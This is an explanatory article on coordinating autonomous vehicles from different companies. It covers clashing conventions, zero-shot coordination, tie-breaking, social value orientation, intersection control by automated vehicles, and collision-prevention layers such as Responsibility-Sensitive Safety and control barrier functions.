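Two companies' policies can each work perfectly in their own tests and still fail when their vehicles meet. Suppose the first company's vehicles follow the rule "whichever is nearer a passing place reverses", while the second's follow "whichever is going downhill reverses". Car X, from the second company, is going uphill with a passing place close behind it. Car Y, from the first, is coming downhill, and its nearest passing place is much farther back. Under X's rule Y should reverse, and under Y's rule X should, so both cars wait.

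| | Y follows the passing-place rule | Y follows the downhill rule |
|---|---|---|
| **X follows the passing-place rule** | X reverses, Y proceeds | Both reverse |
| **X follows the downhill rule** | Neither reverses | Y reverses, X proceeds |

Two vehicles that follow the same rule always get through, but two with different rules either both reverse or both stay put, depending on which company's vehicle is going uphill. Neither company would find this problem by testing only its own vehicles together, however many tests it ran.

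Both rules give the same result when the downhill car is also the one nearer a passing place. If the slope and the passing places are unrelated, the rules conflict in half of all meetings, so each policy succeeds 100% of the time with its own copies and 50% of the time with the other company's.

Fleet size affects which company's vehicles get stuck more often. For example, company A might run 80% of the robotaxis on a city's narrow streets and company B the other 20%. If vehicles meet at random, and only get stuck in half of their encounters with the other company's vehicles, a vehicle from A meets one from B in 20% of its encounters and gets stuck in 10%, while a vehicle from B meets one from A in 80% and gets stuck in 40%. B's software would appear to be four times as bad, although the two companies' rules are equally good.

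Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a clash of this kind in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In a simulated driving task, two AI agents based on language models, one specialised in American driving conventions and the other in Indian ones, had to make way for an emergency vehicle. American drivers pull over to the right, whereas traffic in India keeps to the left. Each convention clears a path if everyone follows it, but not if neighbouring cars move to opposite sides.

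The specialised agents failed to make way 77.5% of the time, compared with 5% for the same kind of models without the specialisation. This suggests that learning one country's rules thoroughly can make an agent worse at dealing with agents that learned different rules. But these were language models in a simple simulation, not driving policies running on real vehicles. A company operating in one city would normally give its vehicles the local rules, so the result is more relevant to habits that no traffic code covers, such as who reverses on a narrow street.

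### Coordinating with strangers

Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating successfully with partners never met in training. Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method for it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

In their basic example, two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. In self-play, a pair of copies soon settles on one of the nine and receives the full payment. But a pair trained separately will probably settle on a different one. If each pair settles on one of the nine at random, players from different pairs match only one time in nine, so their average payment is about 0.11.

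A sensible stranger would choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Other-play gets a policy to do this by shuffling the interchangeable parts of the game during training. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π, π), the expected reward when policy π plays with its own copy. Other-play instead maximises

E[ J(π, φ(π)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, and E is the average over all such relabellings. If the policy favours lever 3, its relabelled partner is equally likely to choose any of the nine, so the average payoff is again 0.11. Relabelling never moves the tenth lever, which still pays 0.9. The policy therefore learns to choose it.

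Hu, Lerer and colleagues also tested the idea in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Ordinary self-play policies scored about 24 with their own copies but only about 2.5 with policies from other training runs. Adding other-play raised the score with policies from other runs to about 15 and left the score with copies almost unchanged. However, the partners had all trained with the same method, and rival car companies may use different ones.

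At an intersection, other-play would favour rules that have a practical reason. Suppose car A arrives one second before car B, and each needs three seconds to cross. B waits two seconds if A goes first, whereas A waits four seconds if B goes first. "First to arrive goes first" so wastes less time than "last to arrive goes first", and two companies could discover this independently. For the same reason, they might both learn that the vehicle nearer a passing place should reverse.

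But many road rules are arbitrary. Driving on the right works no better than driving on the left, so other-play that treated the two sides as interchangeable would give vehicles no basis for choosing one. Such rules need to come from the traffic code and stay fixed during training. Other-play also can't break the tie between two cars in perfectly mirrored positions, and it depends on designers knowing which parts of the situation are interchangeable.

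#### Practising with varied partners

Another approach is to train a policy with many different partners. This made Tang's merging vehicles more reliable in changed traffic, but the test traffic contained only kinds of driver already used in training, so the result is not evidence of zero-shot coordination.

In the narrow-street example, half of the other vehicles might follow the passing-place rule and half the downhill rule. A vehicle that cannot tell which rule the other is following will be wrong half the time when the rules disagree. It does better by waiting two seconds and reversing only if the other vehicle has not started to reverse.

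The new policy works with both kinds of partner but fails when both vehicles use it. Each waits two seconds and then reverses, so the street stays blocked. A flexible policy therefore needs a tie-break for when the other vehicle's policy is also flexible.

A more convincing test would pair every company's policy with every other company's in simulation, including some policies that had no part in training. With three companies, there are only three pairs. The difficulty is mostly commercial, because each company would have to give the others, or a neutral tester, a working copy of its policy.

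### Breaking the tie

A fixed tie-break is easy to apply if all vehicles use the same one. Vehicles that meet head-on have opposite compass headings, so exactly one of them has a heading from 0° (north) up to, but not including, 180° (south). A standard could say that this vehicle proceeds and the other reverses. On a street that runs exactly north to south, small compass errors could make both vehicles proceed or both reverse, but they could use the street's direction from a shared map instead.

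The rule would also need an exception for a vehicle that cannot reverse. In the November standoff, requiring the Cybercab to back up would not have helped, because a Waymo was right behind it.

Random waiting needs no map or shared numbering. Suppose each stationary car waits a random time between 0 and 5 seconds before moving, needs half a second to notice that another has started, and stays put if one has. Two cars start too close together with probability

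1 − (1 − 0.5/5)² = 0.19.

The cars settle the order on the first attempt 81% of the time and within three attempts 99.3% of the time. With three cars, the first attempt succeeds 73% of the time. Randomness works much better here than in the two-car crossing game because the cars can see who has started before they commit, although they still have to move slowly enough to stop.

But companies could exploit such a rule. If one fleet's vehicles wait up to 2 seconds and another's wait up to 10, the first fleet's vehicle will start first 90% of the time. A common rule would have to set both the range of waiting times and how a vehicle responds when another starts.

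### Asking a person for help

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which wrote to seven companies in 2026, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, concluded that the industry still relies on remote workers to help vehicles through difficult situations. At Waymo, these workers give advice but do not take control of the vehicle, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

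Human help is probably the most useful remedy for an isolated standoff, because a person can recognise that a driveway is free or that a car behind has left room. It is less dependable when many vehicles need help at once. During the power cut, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and SFMTA reports that one member of staff spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

Since then, Waymo has added alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark an area as having a blackout, so that vehicles there request confirmation less often. These changes address the known cause, but they would do less for a flood or an earthquake that confused the vehicles in some new way.

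When remote help fails, emergency crews may have to get the vehicle out of the way. Firefighters may first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the vehicle, and finally move it themselves if the company releases control. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, city officials and Waymo agreed at a later hearing that companies rely too much on emergency crews for this.

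A standoff is harder to resolve when the vehicles belong to different companies, because Waymo's remote workers can advise a Waymo but not a Cybercab. If each company's worker independently tells its vehicle to reverse, the workers repeat the vehicles' mistake. To avoid this, they would need a shared phone line or a rule about which company's vehicle moves first.

### Agreeing by message

Vehicles could also negotiate in ordinary language. Cui and colleagues' vehicles did this well when overtaking, but only after practising together and agreeing on a strategy. Vehicles from different companies would share a language but would not have practised together, so their developers would need to agree on a procedure beforehand.

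Standard manoeuvre messages provide such a procedure in a form that computers can process quickly. SAE International's taxonomy of cooperative driving, known as J3216, distinguishes four kinds of cooperation:

- **Status-sharing:** a vehicle reports where it is and what it has detected.
- **Intent-sharing:** it reports what it plans to do.
- **Agreement-seeking:** vehicles exchange proposals until they agree on a plan.
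- **Prescriptive:** a vehicle follows an instruction from an authorised sender, such as a roadside unit.

On a blocked street, status-sharing might inform one vehicle that the other has a driveway behind it. Intent-sharing might show that both are about to reverse, but both could then change their plans. Agreement-seeking is the first kind of cooperation that requires them to settle on one plan before moving.

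In a typical design, each vehicle broadcasts its planned path. If a vehicle would prefer a path that conflicts with another vehicle's plan, it broadcasts that path too. If the other vehicle can make room, it changes its plan and broadcasts the new one. The first vehicle switches to its preferred path only after that broadcast. If the other vehicle declines or doesn't answer, the first keeps to its original plan. This protects against the first vehicle moving too early, but a standoff continues if the request goes unanswered.

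J3216 only defines terms. A separate SAE standard, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), specifies how vehicles can propose and agree on manoeuvres. The European standards body ETSI described its own Manoeuvre Coordination Service in a 2024 technical report, which is a step towards a specification and does not bind manufacturers. Publishing a standard does not ensure that competing fleets install compatible radios and software, and 凤凰网 reports that the three companies' vehicles in Austin could not communicate with one another.

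Even with compatible radios, two vehicles can request the same space at the same moment, or both offer to reverse. The protocol then needs a rule for which message to follow, such as the one with the earlier timestamp or, if the timestamps are equal, the one from the vehicle with the lower number.

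## What happens when vehicles and drivers want different things?

A shared tie-breaking rule can decide which vehicle goes first, but it can't decide whose time matters more. A robotaxi company mainly wants its own passengers to arrive on time, and a human driver wants to get home. Most multi-agent studies leave out this conflict by giving every vehicle the same reward.

If a vehicle slows down to let another overtake, it might lose 1 point while the other gains 3. Like vehicles that block both lanes of a highway, it learns to make room if trained on the team's reward, but not if trained only on its own. With separate rewards there is no single total to maximise, and training can settle on behaviour that leaves every vehicle worse off. VDN and QMIX don't fit this case because they need one team reward to divide up.

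### Weighing other vehicles' interests

Researchers often describe a vehicle's attitude to others by its social value orientation, a measure that comes from social psychology. It is an angle φ that mixes the vehicle's own reward with other vehicles' rewards:

R = r_own cos φ + r_others sin φ

An angle describes how a vehicle weighs its own reward against the rewards of others. At 0° it considers only its own reward, at 45° it gives both equal weight, and at 90° it considers only the others' rewards. At a negative angle, it gains when the others lose.

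In the overtaking example, slowing down is worth −cos φ + 3 sin φ to a vehicle with angle φ. This is positive when tan φ is above 1/3, so the vehicle slows if φ is more than about 18°. Slowing is worth −0.46 at 10° and 0.63 at 30°.

Whether the vehicle slows also depends on which other vehicles the formula counts. If slowing delays two vehicles behind and each loses 1 point, the other vehicles gain only 1 point in total, so the vehicle slows only above 45°. If the formula uses the others' average reward instead of their total, the threshold rises to about 72°.

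*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises using a single angle because it doesn't distinguish reckless drivers, who care little about anyone's welfare including their own, from selfish ones. The paper also points out that drivers can't normally observe one another's goals, so they can realistically consider only each other's safety and comfort. This is less of a problem in training, where the simulator can supply every vehicle's reward.

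### Learning how much neighbours should count

CoPO (coordinated policy optimisation) learns the angle during training, instead of having a designer try many angles and keep the best. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to simulate realistic traffic, in which each vehicle pursues its own goal but sometimes cooperates.

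Each vehicle draws its angle from a bell curve and trains on a mixture of its own reward and the average reward of nearby vehicles. The algorithm then estimates how a small change in the curve's centre or width would alter the trained policies, and therefore the average reward of all the vehicles. It adjusts the curve to raise that average.

The team tested CoPO in five MetaDrive scenarios with 10 to 40 vehicles at the start, using eight random seeds. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations.

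| Reward used in training | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own only** | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| **Neighbours' average only** | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| **All vehicles' average** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Learned mixture (CoPO)** | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |

The learned mixture helped most at the intersection, where vehicles trained on their own reward tended to rush into the middle and block it. At the roundabout, the 3-point gain was about as large as the variation between seeds.

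Training on the average reward of all vehicles failed completely. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of connecting one vehicle's action with an average over so many others. Later work supports this explanation. *COIN*, which criticises CoPO for using the overall reward only to set the angle, successfully trained vehicles directly on that reward with the help of a more detailed critic.

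### Making room for human drivers

CoPO controls every vehicle on the road. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, instead trained four automated vehicles to drive among 20 simulated human drivers on a highway, where one more vehicle was trying to merge from a ramp. They divided the weight on others into cooperation with automated vehicles and sympathy for human drivers:

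R = r_own cos φ + (R_AV sin θ + R_HV cos θ) sin φ

Here R_AV is the reward of the other automated vehicles, and R_HV is the reward of the human drivers. At θ = 90° a vehicle helps only other automated vehicles, and at 45° it gives both groups equal weight.

When only one of the four automated vehicles was altruistic, a human driver failed to merge in 74.4% of tests. When all four were altruistic, the driver failed in 12.2% of tests, and vehicles travelled 334 metres on average instead of 269. In one run, an automated vehicle slowed to hold back the traffic behind it, then changed lanes to open a gap, while the vehicles ahead sped up.

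These figures are a poor guide to ordinary merges because the team designed the scenario so that no vehicle could make enough room alone. Vehicles also could not stop on the ramp, so a failed merge ended in a crash. The reward included a bonus for a successful merge that was about ten times as influential as the other terms, so the vehicles may have learned to earn that bonus rather than to be considerate in general.

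A companion study, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021), tested automated vehicles trained to help only each other. They let another automated vehicle merge in almost every test, but a human driver trying to merge usually failed. Training automated vehicles to cooperate with each other therefore does not ensure that they will make room for human drivers.

In both studies, the best results came from an angle between selfish and selfless. A strongly sympathetic vehicle stayed slow and held up the traffic behind it until the other driver had merged. A less sympathetic one braked briefly to create a gap, then sped up and passed the merging vehicle, which still merged.

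### What if human drivers take up the space?

Making room may achieve nothing if other drivers immediately take the space. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) analyses this mathematically for a weaving area, where vehicles join and leave through the outer lane. Drivers going straight on can stay in that lane or move to the inner one. Selfish drivers keep switching until neither lane is quicker.

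Suppose that 65 of 100 such drivers would move over, but total delay would be lowest if 70 did. If 20 of the vehicles are automated and all 20 move over to reduce total delay, the inner lane becomes less attractive to human drivers. Only 45 humans then move over, so the total is still 65 and the delay is unchanged. The automated vehicles reduce the delay only once there are more than 65 of them.

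In Wang, He and Li's numerical example, delay began to fall when 65% to 70% of vehicles were automated. With several types of driver and several degrees of altruism, delay began to fall at about 75% and levelled off near 80%. Partly altruistic vehicles reduced delay less than fully altruistic ones.

That last result seems to contradict Toghi and colleagues because the two models define full altruism differently. In this model, a fully altruistic vehicle minimises everyone's delay, including its own, whereas at 90° in the earlier formula, a vehicle ignores its own reward. The thresholds depend on human drivers responding fully to small differences in delay, which they may not be able to judge on a short stretch of road.

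Selfish vehicles do not always make traffic worse. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) trained automated vehicles to choose lanes on a 1,000-metre ring road in the traffic simulator SUMO. They rewarded each vehicle only for its own speed and penalised it for changing lanes. Across 12 combinations of traffic density and automated share, average speeds for both the automated vehicles and the simulated human drivers were at most 4% lower than under SUMO's standard lane-changing rules, and in some settings speeds and total flow improved.

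This is partly because automated vehicles in this simulation could follow one another at a gap of 1 second, while human drivers kept a gap of 1.5 seconds. By grouping together, the automated vehicles freed space for everyone. Chen, Li and Zhang used a bargaining model to estimate that human drivers received about 65% of the benefit. But the simulated ring road had no merges or crossings, so no one had to let another vehicle go first.

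### How many automated vehicles does an intersection need?

At an intersection, a few automated vehicles can control many human drivers by stopping in front of them. *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the traffic simulator SUMO, using real intersection layouts from Colorado Springs and traffic based on the city's vehicle counts. The simulation switched off the traffic lights and left the automated vehicles to regulate the flow.

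An automated vehicle within 30 metres of the intersection decides once a second whether to stop at the entrance or go. If it stops, the human drivers behind it in that lane must stop too. The vehicle bases its decision on its distance from the intersection, which parts of the intersection are occupied, and the estimated queue and waiting time in each direction, which it receives by radio from other automated vehicles.

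All the automated vehicles share one policy, trained with an improved form of deep Q-learning. A separate rule keeps a vehicle out of the intersection if it would conflict with traffic already inside. If several vehicles from conflicting directions choose to enter, the rule admits the one with the highest priority, based on waiting time and queue length. Without this rule, none of the three learning algorithms tested reduced waiting times.

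At one intersection with no lights and no automated vehicles, congestion formed at 200 vehicles per hour. When 5% of the vehicles were automated, the intersection handled 700 per hour without congestion. However, traffic counted as congested only when its average speed fell below 1 metre per second, so very slow traffic could still count as uncongested.

Outperforming traffic lights required a much larger share. The table shows the change in average waiting time compared with the city's signal programme at the four intersections used in training.

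| Share of automated vehicles | Intersection I | Intersection II | Intersection III | Intersection IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | +15% | −42% | +41% | +16% |
| **60%** | 0% | −49% | +3% | −8% |
| **70%** | −26% | −49% | −3% | −10% |
| **100%** | −42% | −53% | −22% | −67% |

With 50% automated vehicles, waits were longer than with the lights at three of the four intersections. With 70%, they were shorter at all four, although only slightly at intersection III. The same policy also worked at two real intersections it had not trained on. At one, it began to outperform the lights when between 60% and 70% of vehicles were automated. At the other, a three-way junction, it did so at 40%.

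The measure of waiting includes only the time a vehicle stands still within 30 metres of the intersection, which is enough room for about six cars per lane. It leaves out delay from waiting farther back in a long queue or crawling forward.

The team also simulated a power cut. One intersection gridlocked within 15 minutes of the lights failing when all the drivers were human, but waiting times stayed stable when 50% of the vehicles were automated. In the real San Francisco power cut, however, automated vehicles added to the jams.

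### Who has to wait?

The average wait can be short even when some cars wait a very long time. Suppose a side road meets a busy main road, and letting in one side-road car takes the time in which two main-road cars could cross. A policy that maximises the number of cars getting through will never let the side-road car in while the main road stays busy.

Other objectives give different answers. Suppose one car is waiting on the side road and nine are approaching on the main road:

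| Plan | Side-road car's wait | Main-road cars' waits | Average wait | Longest wait | Sum of squared waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All nine go first** | 40 s | None | 4.0 s | 40 s | 1,600 |
| **Three go first** | 10 s | 6 s for each of six cars | 4.6 s | 10 s | 316 |
| **Side-road car goes first** | 8 s | 7 s for each of nine cars | 7.1 s | 8 s | 505 |

Minimising the average leaves the side-road car waiting for 40 seconds. Minimising the longest wait delays all nine main-road cars to save the side-road car 2 seconds compared with the middle plan. MAPS used a similar worst-off objective, but for rewards rather than waiting times. Minimising the sum of the squared waits favours the middle plan.

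Minimising the average wait ignores how long each car has already waited, so it can keep postponing a side-road car as more traffic arrives, just as a scheduler can keep postponing a lorry. Minimising the sum of squared waits increasingly favours letting the car go, because each further delay adds more to the total. An extra 10 seconds adds 100 for a car that has just arrived and 900 for one that has already waited 40 seconds.

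The reward used by Wang, Li and colleagues has a similar effect. A vehicle gains points for going and loses points for stopping, in proportion to the average wait in its direction. The priority rule also favours directions that have waited longer. If the rule gives equal weight to seconds waited and vehicles queued, a lone car that has waited 30 seconds scores 15.5 and goes ahead of a queue of eight that has waited 10 seconds, which scores 9.

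Even so, waits were uneven. In a test with 70% automated vehicles, the team retrained the policy to control right turns as well. The average wait fell from 19.9 to 18.3 seconds, but northbound traffic going straight on waited 31.7 seconds instead of 21.1, while westbound traffic turning right waited only 0.2 seconds. Some of this difference is reasonable, since right turns cross few other paths. These figures are averages for whole directions, so individual vehicles could have waited much longer.

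Any of these objectives could usefully include the limit on individual waits that a scheduler needs. For example, a car that has waited 60 seconds could get the next safe turn. In very heavy traffic, many cars would reach the limit at once and would then need to go in order of arrival.

### Taking advantage of vehicles that always yield

In the two-car crossing game, a driver who meets a vehicle that always yields gets 1 point by going and −1 by yielding. The driver therefore does better by going, and if enough drivers do the same, the yielding vehicle may never get across.

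In theory, the vehicle could prevent this by going ahead slightly more than 2% of the time, because the risk of a crash would then make yielding the better choice for the driver. But no company would deliberately risk a crash to discourage rude drivers. If people know that the vehicle will always brake in time, they risk little by cutting in front of it.

Rival fleets have a similar problem. Suppose two companies' vehicles meet twice, and each has one chance to make room for the other. A company that makes room loses 1 point and its rival gains 3. If both make room, each gains 2 points overall, and if neither does, both get 0. Each company does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both make room than if neither does.

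If the fleets meet often and can recognise each other's vehicles, each could help only as long as the other does. Otherwise, a regulator could require them to make room in specified situations.

The yield-sign study and Tang's merging tests provide good evidence that learning vehicles exploit simulated drivers who yield. The evidence about people is much less direct. Wang, Li and colleagues note that when automated vehicles are scarce, simulated human drivers can change lanes to get around a stopped one. In Chen, Li and Zhang's simulation, human drivers got most of the benefit, but the automated vehicles lost little or nothing.

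The simulated drivers in these studies follow fixed formulas, so they cannot learn that automated vehicles readily give way. A better test would have people repeatedly meet the same cautious vehicle in a driving simulator and measure whether those people yield less often over time.

Training among less cooperative drivers may help. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Model Diverse Driving Behaviors in Highly Interactive Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, argue that fully cooperative training produces uniform behaviour, which works poorly when vehicles with different driving styles meet on narrow roads. They trained vehicles to give different weights to their own reward and the rewards of others within 40 metres, then used them as traffic to train another vehicle. That vehicle adapted better to new traffic than vehicles trained with standard multi-agent methods. A vehicle trained this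 way can learn to claim its turn by edging forward early, while it still has time to stop.

### Do simulated human drivers react realistically?

Wang, Li and colleagues, Toghi and colleagues, and Chen, Li and Zhang all simulate human driving with the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Separate rules control lane changes. The formula is useful for modelling queues, but it does not cover drivers waving someone through, losing patience or testing whether another driver will back down.

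This could make automated vehicles appear more useful than they are. The simulated intersection became congested at 200 vehicles per hour, or one every 18 seconds on average. Human drivers handle far more traffic at ordinary four-way stops. Some of the improvement from adding 5% automated vehicles may therefore come from correcting a weakness in the simulated drivers. This weakness matters less in the comparison with traffic lights, because lights control when the simulated drivers go.

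The tests could also overstate how much merging drivers need help. Toghi and colleagues acknowledge that their human drivers were conservative, and a bolder driver might have merged without help. When they replaced the merging driver with an automated vehicle, it took more risks and found more opportunities to merge, but still failed in over a third of tests when the other automated vehicles were selfish.

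Models that learn from recorded driving, including the human-like self-play policies, may capture more of this behaviour. But Wang, Li and colleagues point out that most recordings show people driving in ordinary, steady traffic rather than reacting to automated vehicles meant to control that traffic. Toghi and colleagues also note that people tend to drive differently around automated vehicles. Even an accurate model of today's drivers could therefore become outdated as automated vehicles spread.

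## How can a learned policy be kept from causing collisions?

Better models of human drivers would make training more realistic, but a policy could still crash in a situation it had rarely encountered in training. Designers usually discourage crashes with a large penalty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that a penalty alone does not reliably prevent collisions and that the rules against them should be kept outside the learned policy.

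### Why a crash penalty is not enough

Suppose a vehicle is learning to overtake. Each run earns between −1 and 1 if it ends safely and −*r* if it ends in a crash, which happens with probability *p*. Crashes then lower the average reward by *pr*. If *p* is one in a million and *r* is 1,000, the reduction is 0.001. If a completed overtake earns 1 and staying behind the lorry earns −1, a policy that takes this risk earns a higher average reward than one that avoids it if it completes one more overtake in every thousand runs.

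For the risk to matter, *r* must be well above 1/*p*, which here is a million. But such a rare and enormous penalty makes the rewards extremely variable. Their variance is approximately

Var(R) ≈ *pr*²,

which equals 1/*p* when *r* = 1/*p*. With *p* at one in a million, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, although almost every run earns between −1 and 1. To estimate a policy's average reward with a standard error of 0.1, the algorithm would need about 100 million runs. Without crashes, 100 would be enough. If the designer raises *r* to 10 million to be safer, the number of runs rises to 10 billion.

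The algorithm also has to experience crashes to learn from them, and there is a 37% chance that a million runs contain none.

A larger penalty doesn't dependably help, even for policies that crash far more often than one time in a million, as most of the simulated policies in earlier sections do. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025), CoPO's success rate fell from 75% to 66% as the penalty factor rose from 1 to 10. The rate for independent learners rose from 9% at a factor of 1 to 58% at 5, then fell to 18% at 10. A method with control barrier functions, a type of safety layer explained below, succeeded 99% of the time.

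### Learned desires and fixed constraints

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the policy in two. The learned part chooses "desires": a target speed, a position across the road, and a label for each nearby vehicle, which is to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. An unlearned planner then searches for the path with the lowest cost. For a vehicle labelled "give way", the cost is

max(0, t_other − t_own + 0.5),

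where the two times are when each vehicle reaches the point where their paths meet. Arriving 0.2 seconds after the other vehicle costs 0.3, and arriving at least half a second after it costs nothing.

The planner can trade these costs against one another, but its hard constraints rule out any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. Bad desires can therefore make the car slow or indecisive, but can't make the planner choose a path that it predicts will end in a collision.

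Eight other vehicles can be labelled in 6,561 ways, so the learned part makes its choices one at a time. It first chooses whether to change lane, then whether to go, stay or "push" by driving along the lane marking, then whether to change speed, and finally how to label each vehicle. This also shortens the wait for feedback, because the algorithm can evaluate a label after 20 or 30 decisions, while a whole run lasts about 250.

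The team tried this on a double merge, where vehicles enter a shared stretch of road from both sides and some from each side must cross to the other. Each vehicle found out 300 metres in advance which side it needed, and could detect others within 100 metres. The policies first imitated human drivers and then improved through self-play, in which one group of vehicles learned while the other kept its policy fixed. The groups swapped roles over 10 rounds.

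Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no collision figures and call the test a demonstration, because it used proprietary software and data. In the design they describe, planned paths covered only one second, but a car travelling at 16 metres per second needs 2.7 seconds to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A path could therefore be clear throughout and still leave the car too close to a stationary vehicle to stop in time.

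### A minimum distance for each pair of vehicles

The same three researchers addressed stopping distances a year later. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for what a careful driver should do and may assume about others. It can constrain any policy, learned or not. The minimum distance behind another car is

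d = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its hardest rate *B* while the rear car accelerates at rate *a* for its whole response time *ρ* and then brakes at only *b*.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second. The rear car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until then, and afterwards brakes at 4. The front car can brake at 8. The distance is

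10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres,

or about two seconds of driving. The shortest safe gap in Yu and colleagues' overtaking reward comes from the same formula with a response time of zero.

If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at rate *b* or harder once its response time has passed, until the gap is safe again. Each car works out its response to every other car separately and applies the strictest limit. Where roads cross, a car on the priority road can drive normally as long as the other car is able to stop before the crossing. A car with priority must still avoid a collision if it can. For example, if a car is stuck in the intersection, an approaching car with a green light must brake if it has enough distance.

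Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if all cars on a multi-lane road follow these rules and stay within the assumed limits, none will collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof for the part of the model that covers braking and following, but not for sideways movement.

### Filtering actions with control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safety margin into a limit on each action. Let *h* be the margin, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle minus the required clearance. A vehicle is safe while *h* is zero or more. The condition is

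h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(now),

where λ is above 0 and at most 1. With λ = 0.2, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by 4 metres in one step, while a margin of 5 metres may shrink by only 1. If the policy proposes an action *u*₀ that breaks this condition, the filter finds the nearest action that meets it:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖², subject to the condition and the limits of the brakes and steering.

Engineers usually turn this into a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Fair and Safe* (2025) uses one in an intersection controller.

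The weakness is that sometimes no action meets the condition. Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres per second approaches a stationary one and makes ten decisions a second, so it covers 1.2 metres per step. With λ = 0.2, the filter does not require braking until the margin falls to 6 metres, but a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) solves this with a filter that looks ahead until every vehicle has stopped. The filter predicts what would happen if each vehicle took its proposed action for one step and then braked as hard as possible along its route. It applies the condition to the smallest margin in that prediction. If the vehicles start in a state from which they could all stop safely, braking remains a safe option at every later step.

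Each vehicle runs its own filter, so the vehicles in a pair must divide up how much closer they may get. The share of vehicle *i* is

(*f*ᵢ + 4.6) ÷ (*f*ᵢ + *f*ⱼ + 9.2),

where *f*ᵢ is how many metres ahead of it the other vehicle is, or zero if the other is behind. A car following another at 20 metres, measured between their centres, gets 84% of the allowance and the car in front gets 16%. This makes sense because the rear car is the one that can close the gap.

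The team tested the filter on simulated copies of a roundabout and an unsignalised intersection in Aachen, with 16 and 12 vehicles. They deliberately used ten policies that had not finished training and crashed often. The table covers 60 one-minute runs for each method, and collisions include touching the edge of the lane.

| Safety layer | Collisions per km | Switches to emergency braking per 1,000 decisions | Vehicles that reached their exits per second |
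|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
| **One-step condition, same vehicle and lane shapes** | 0.61 | – | 0.91 |
| **Best one-step filter from earlier work** | 0.25 | – | 1.12 |
| **Shielding**, which replaces unsafe actions with emergency braking | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| **Look-ahead filter** | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The second and last rows differ only in how far ahead the filter looks, so comparing them gives good evidence that the longer look-ahead prevents collisions. When a one-step filter was used, every collision followed a step in which no action met the condition. The filters that prevented collisions also let more traffic through, since crashed vehicles don't reach their exits.

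The zero collision counts are weaker evidence about real cars, because the simulator moves the vehicles with the same equations that the filter uses to predict their motion. The tests mainly show that the software matches the proof.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that samples many possible continuations of a proposed action and accepts the action if at least one stays safe. Otherwise it uses a safe plan saved from an earlier step. The filter can override a safe action if every sample misses a safe path, but more samples make this less likely. If each sample has a 5% chance of being safe, 100 independent samples will all fail only 0.6% of the time. The paper gives a probabilistic guarantee that the filter overrides an action only when its sampling is unlikely to find a safe continuation.

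#### Training the policy to need less correction

A policy that depends heavily on its filter brakes and swerves more than it should. One remedy is to use the barrier condition in training to penalize actions the filter would reject. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) reports that in simulations of a four-way intersection, this reduced the filter's activity by 87% compared with a reward based on distance and by 32% compared with one based on time to collision.

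Xu and colleagues trained policies with a reward based on their longer look-ahead. Without a filter, these policies had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map they were trained on, compared with 0.86 for policies trained with a time-to-collision reward. On the other map, the rate for the look-ahead policies rose to 0.59, so the reward could not replace the filter there.

The team also kept the filter on during further training and subtracted points each time the filter changed an action. The vehicles had no collisions during this training. When the team then switched the filter off, the vehicles had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.89 before this training.

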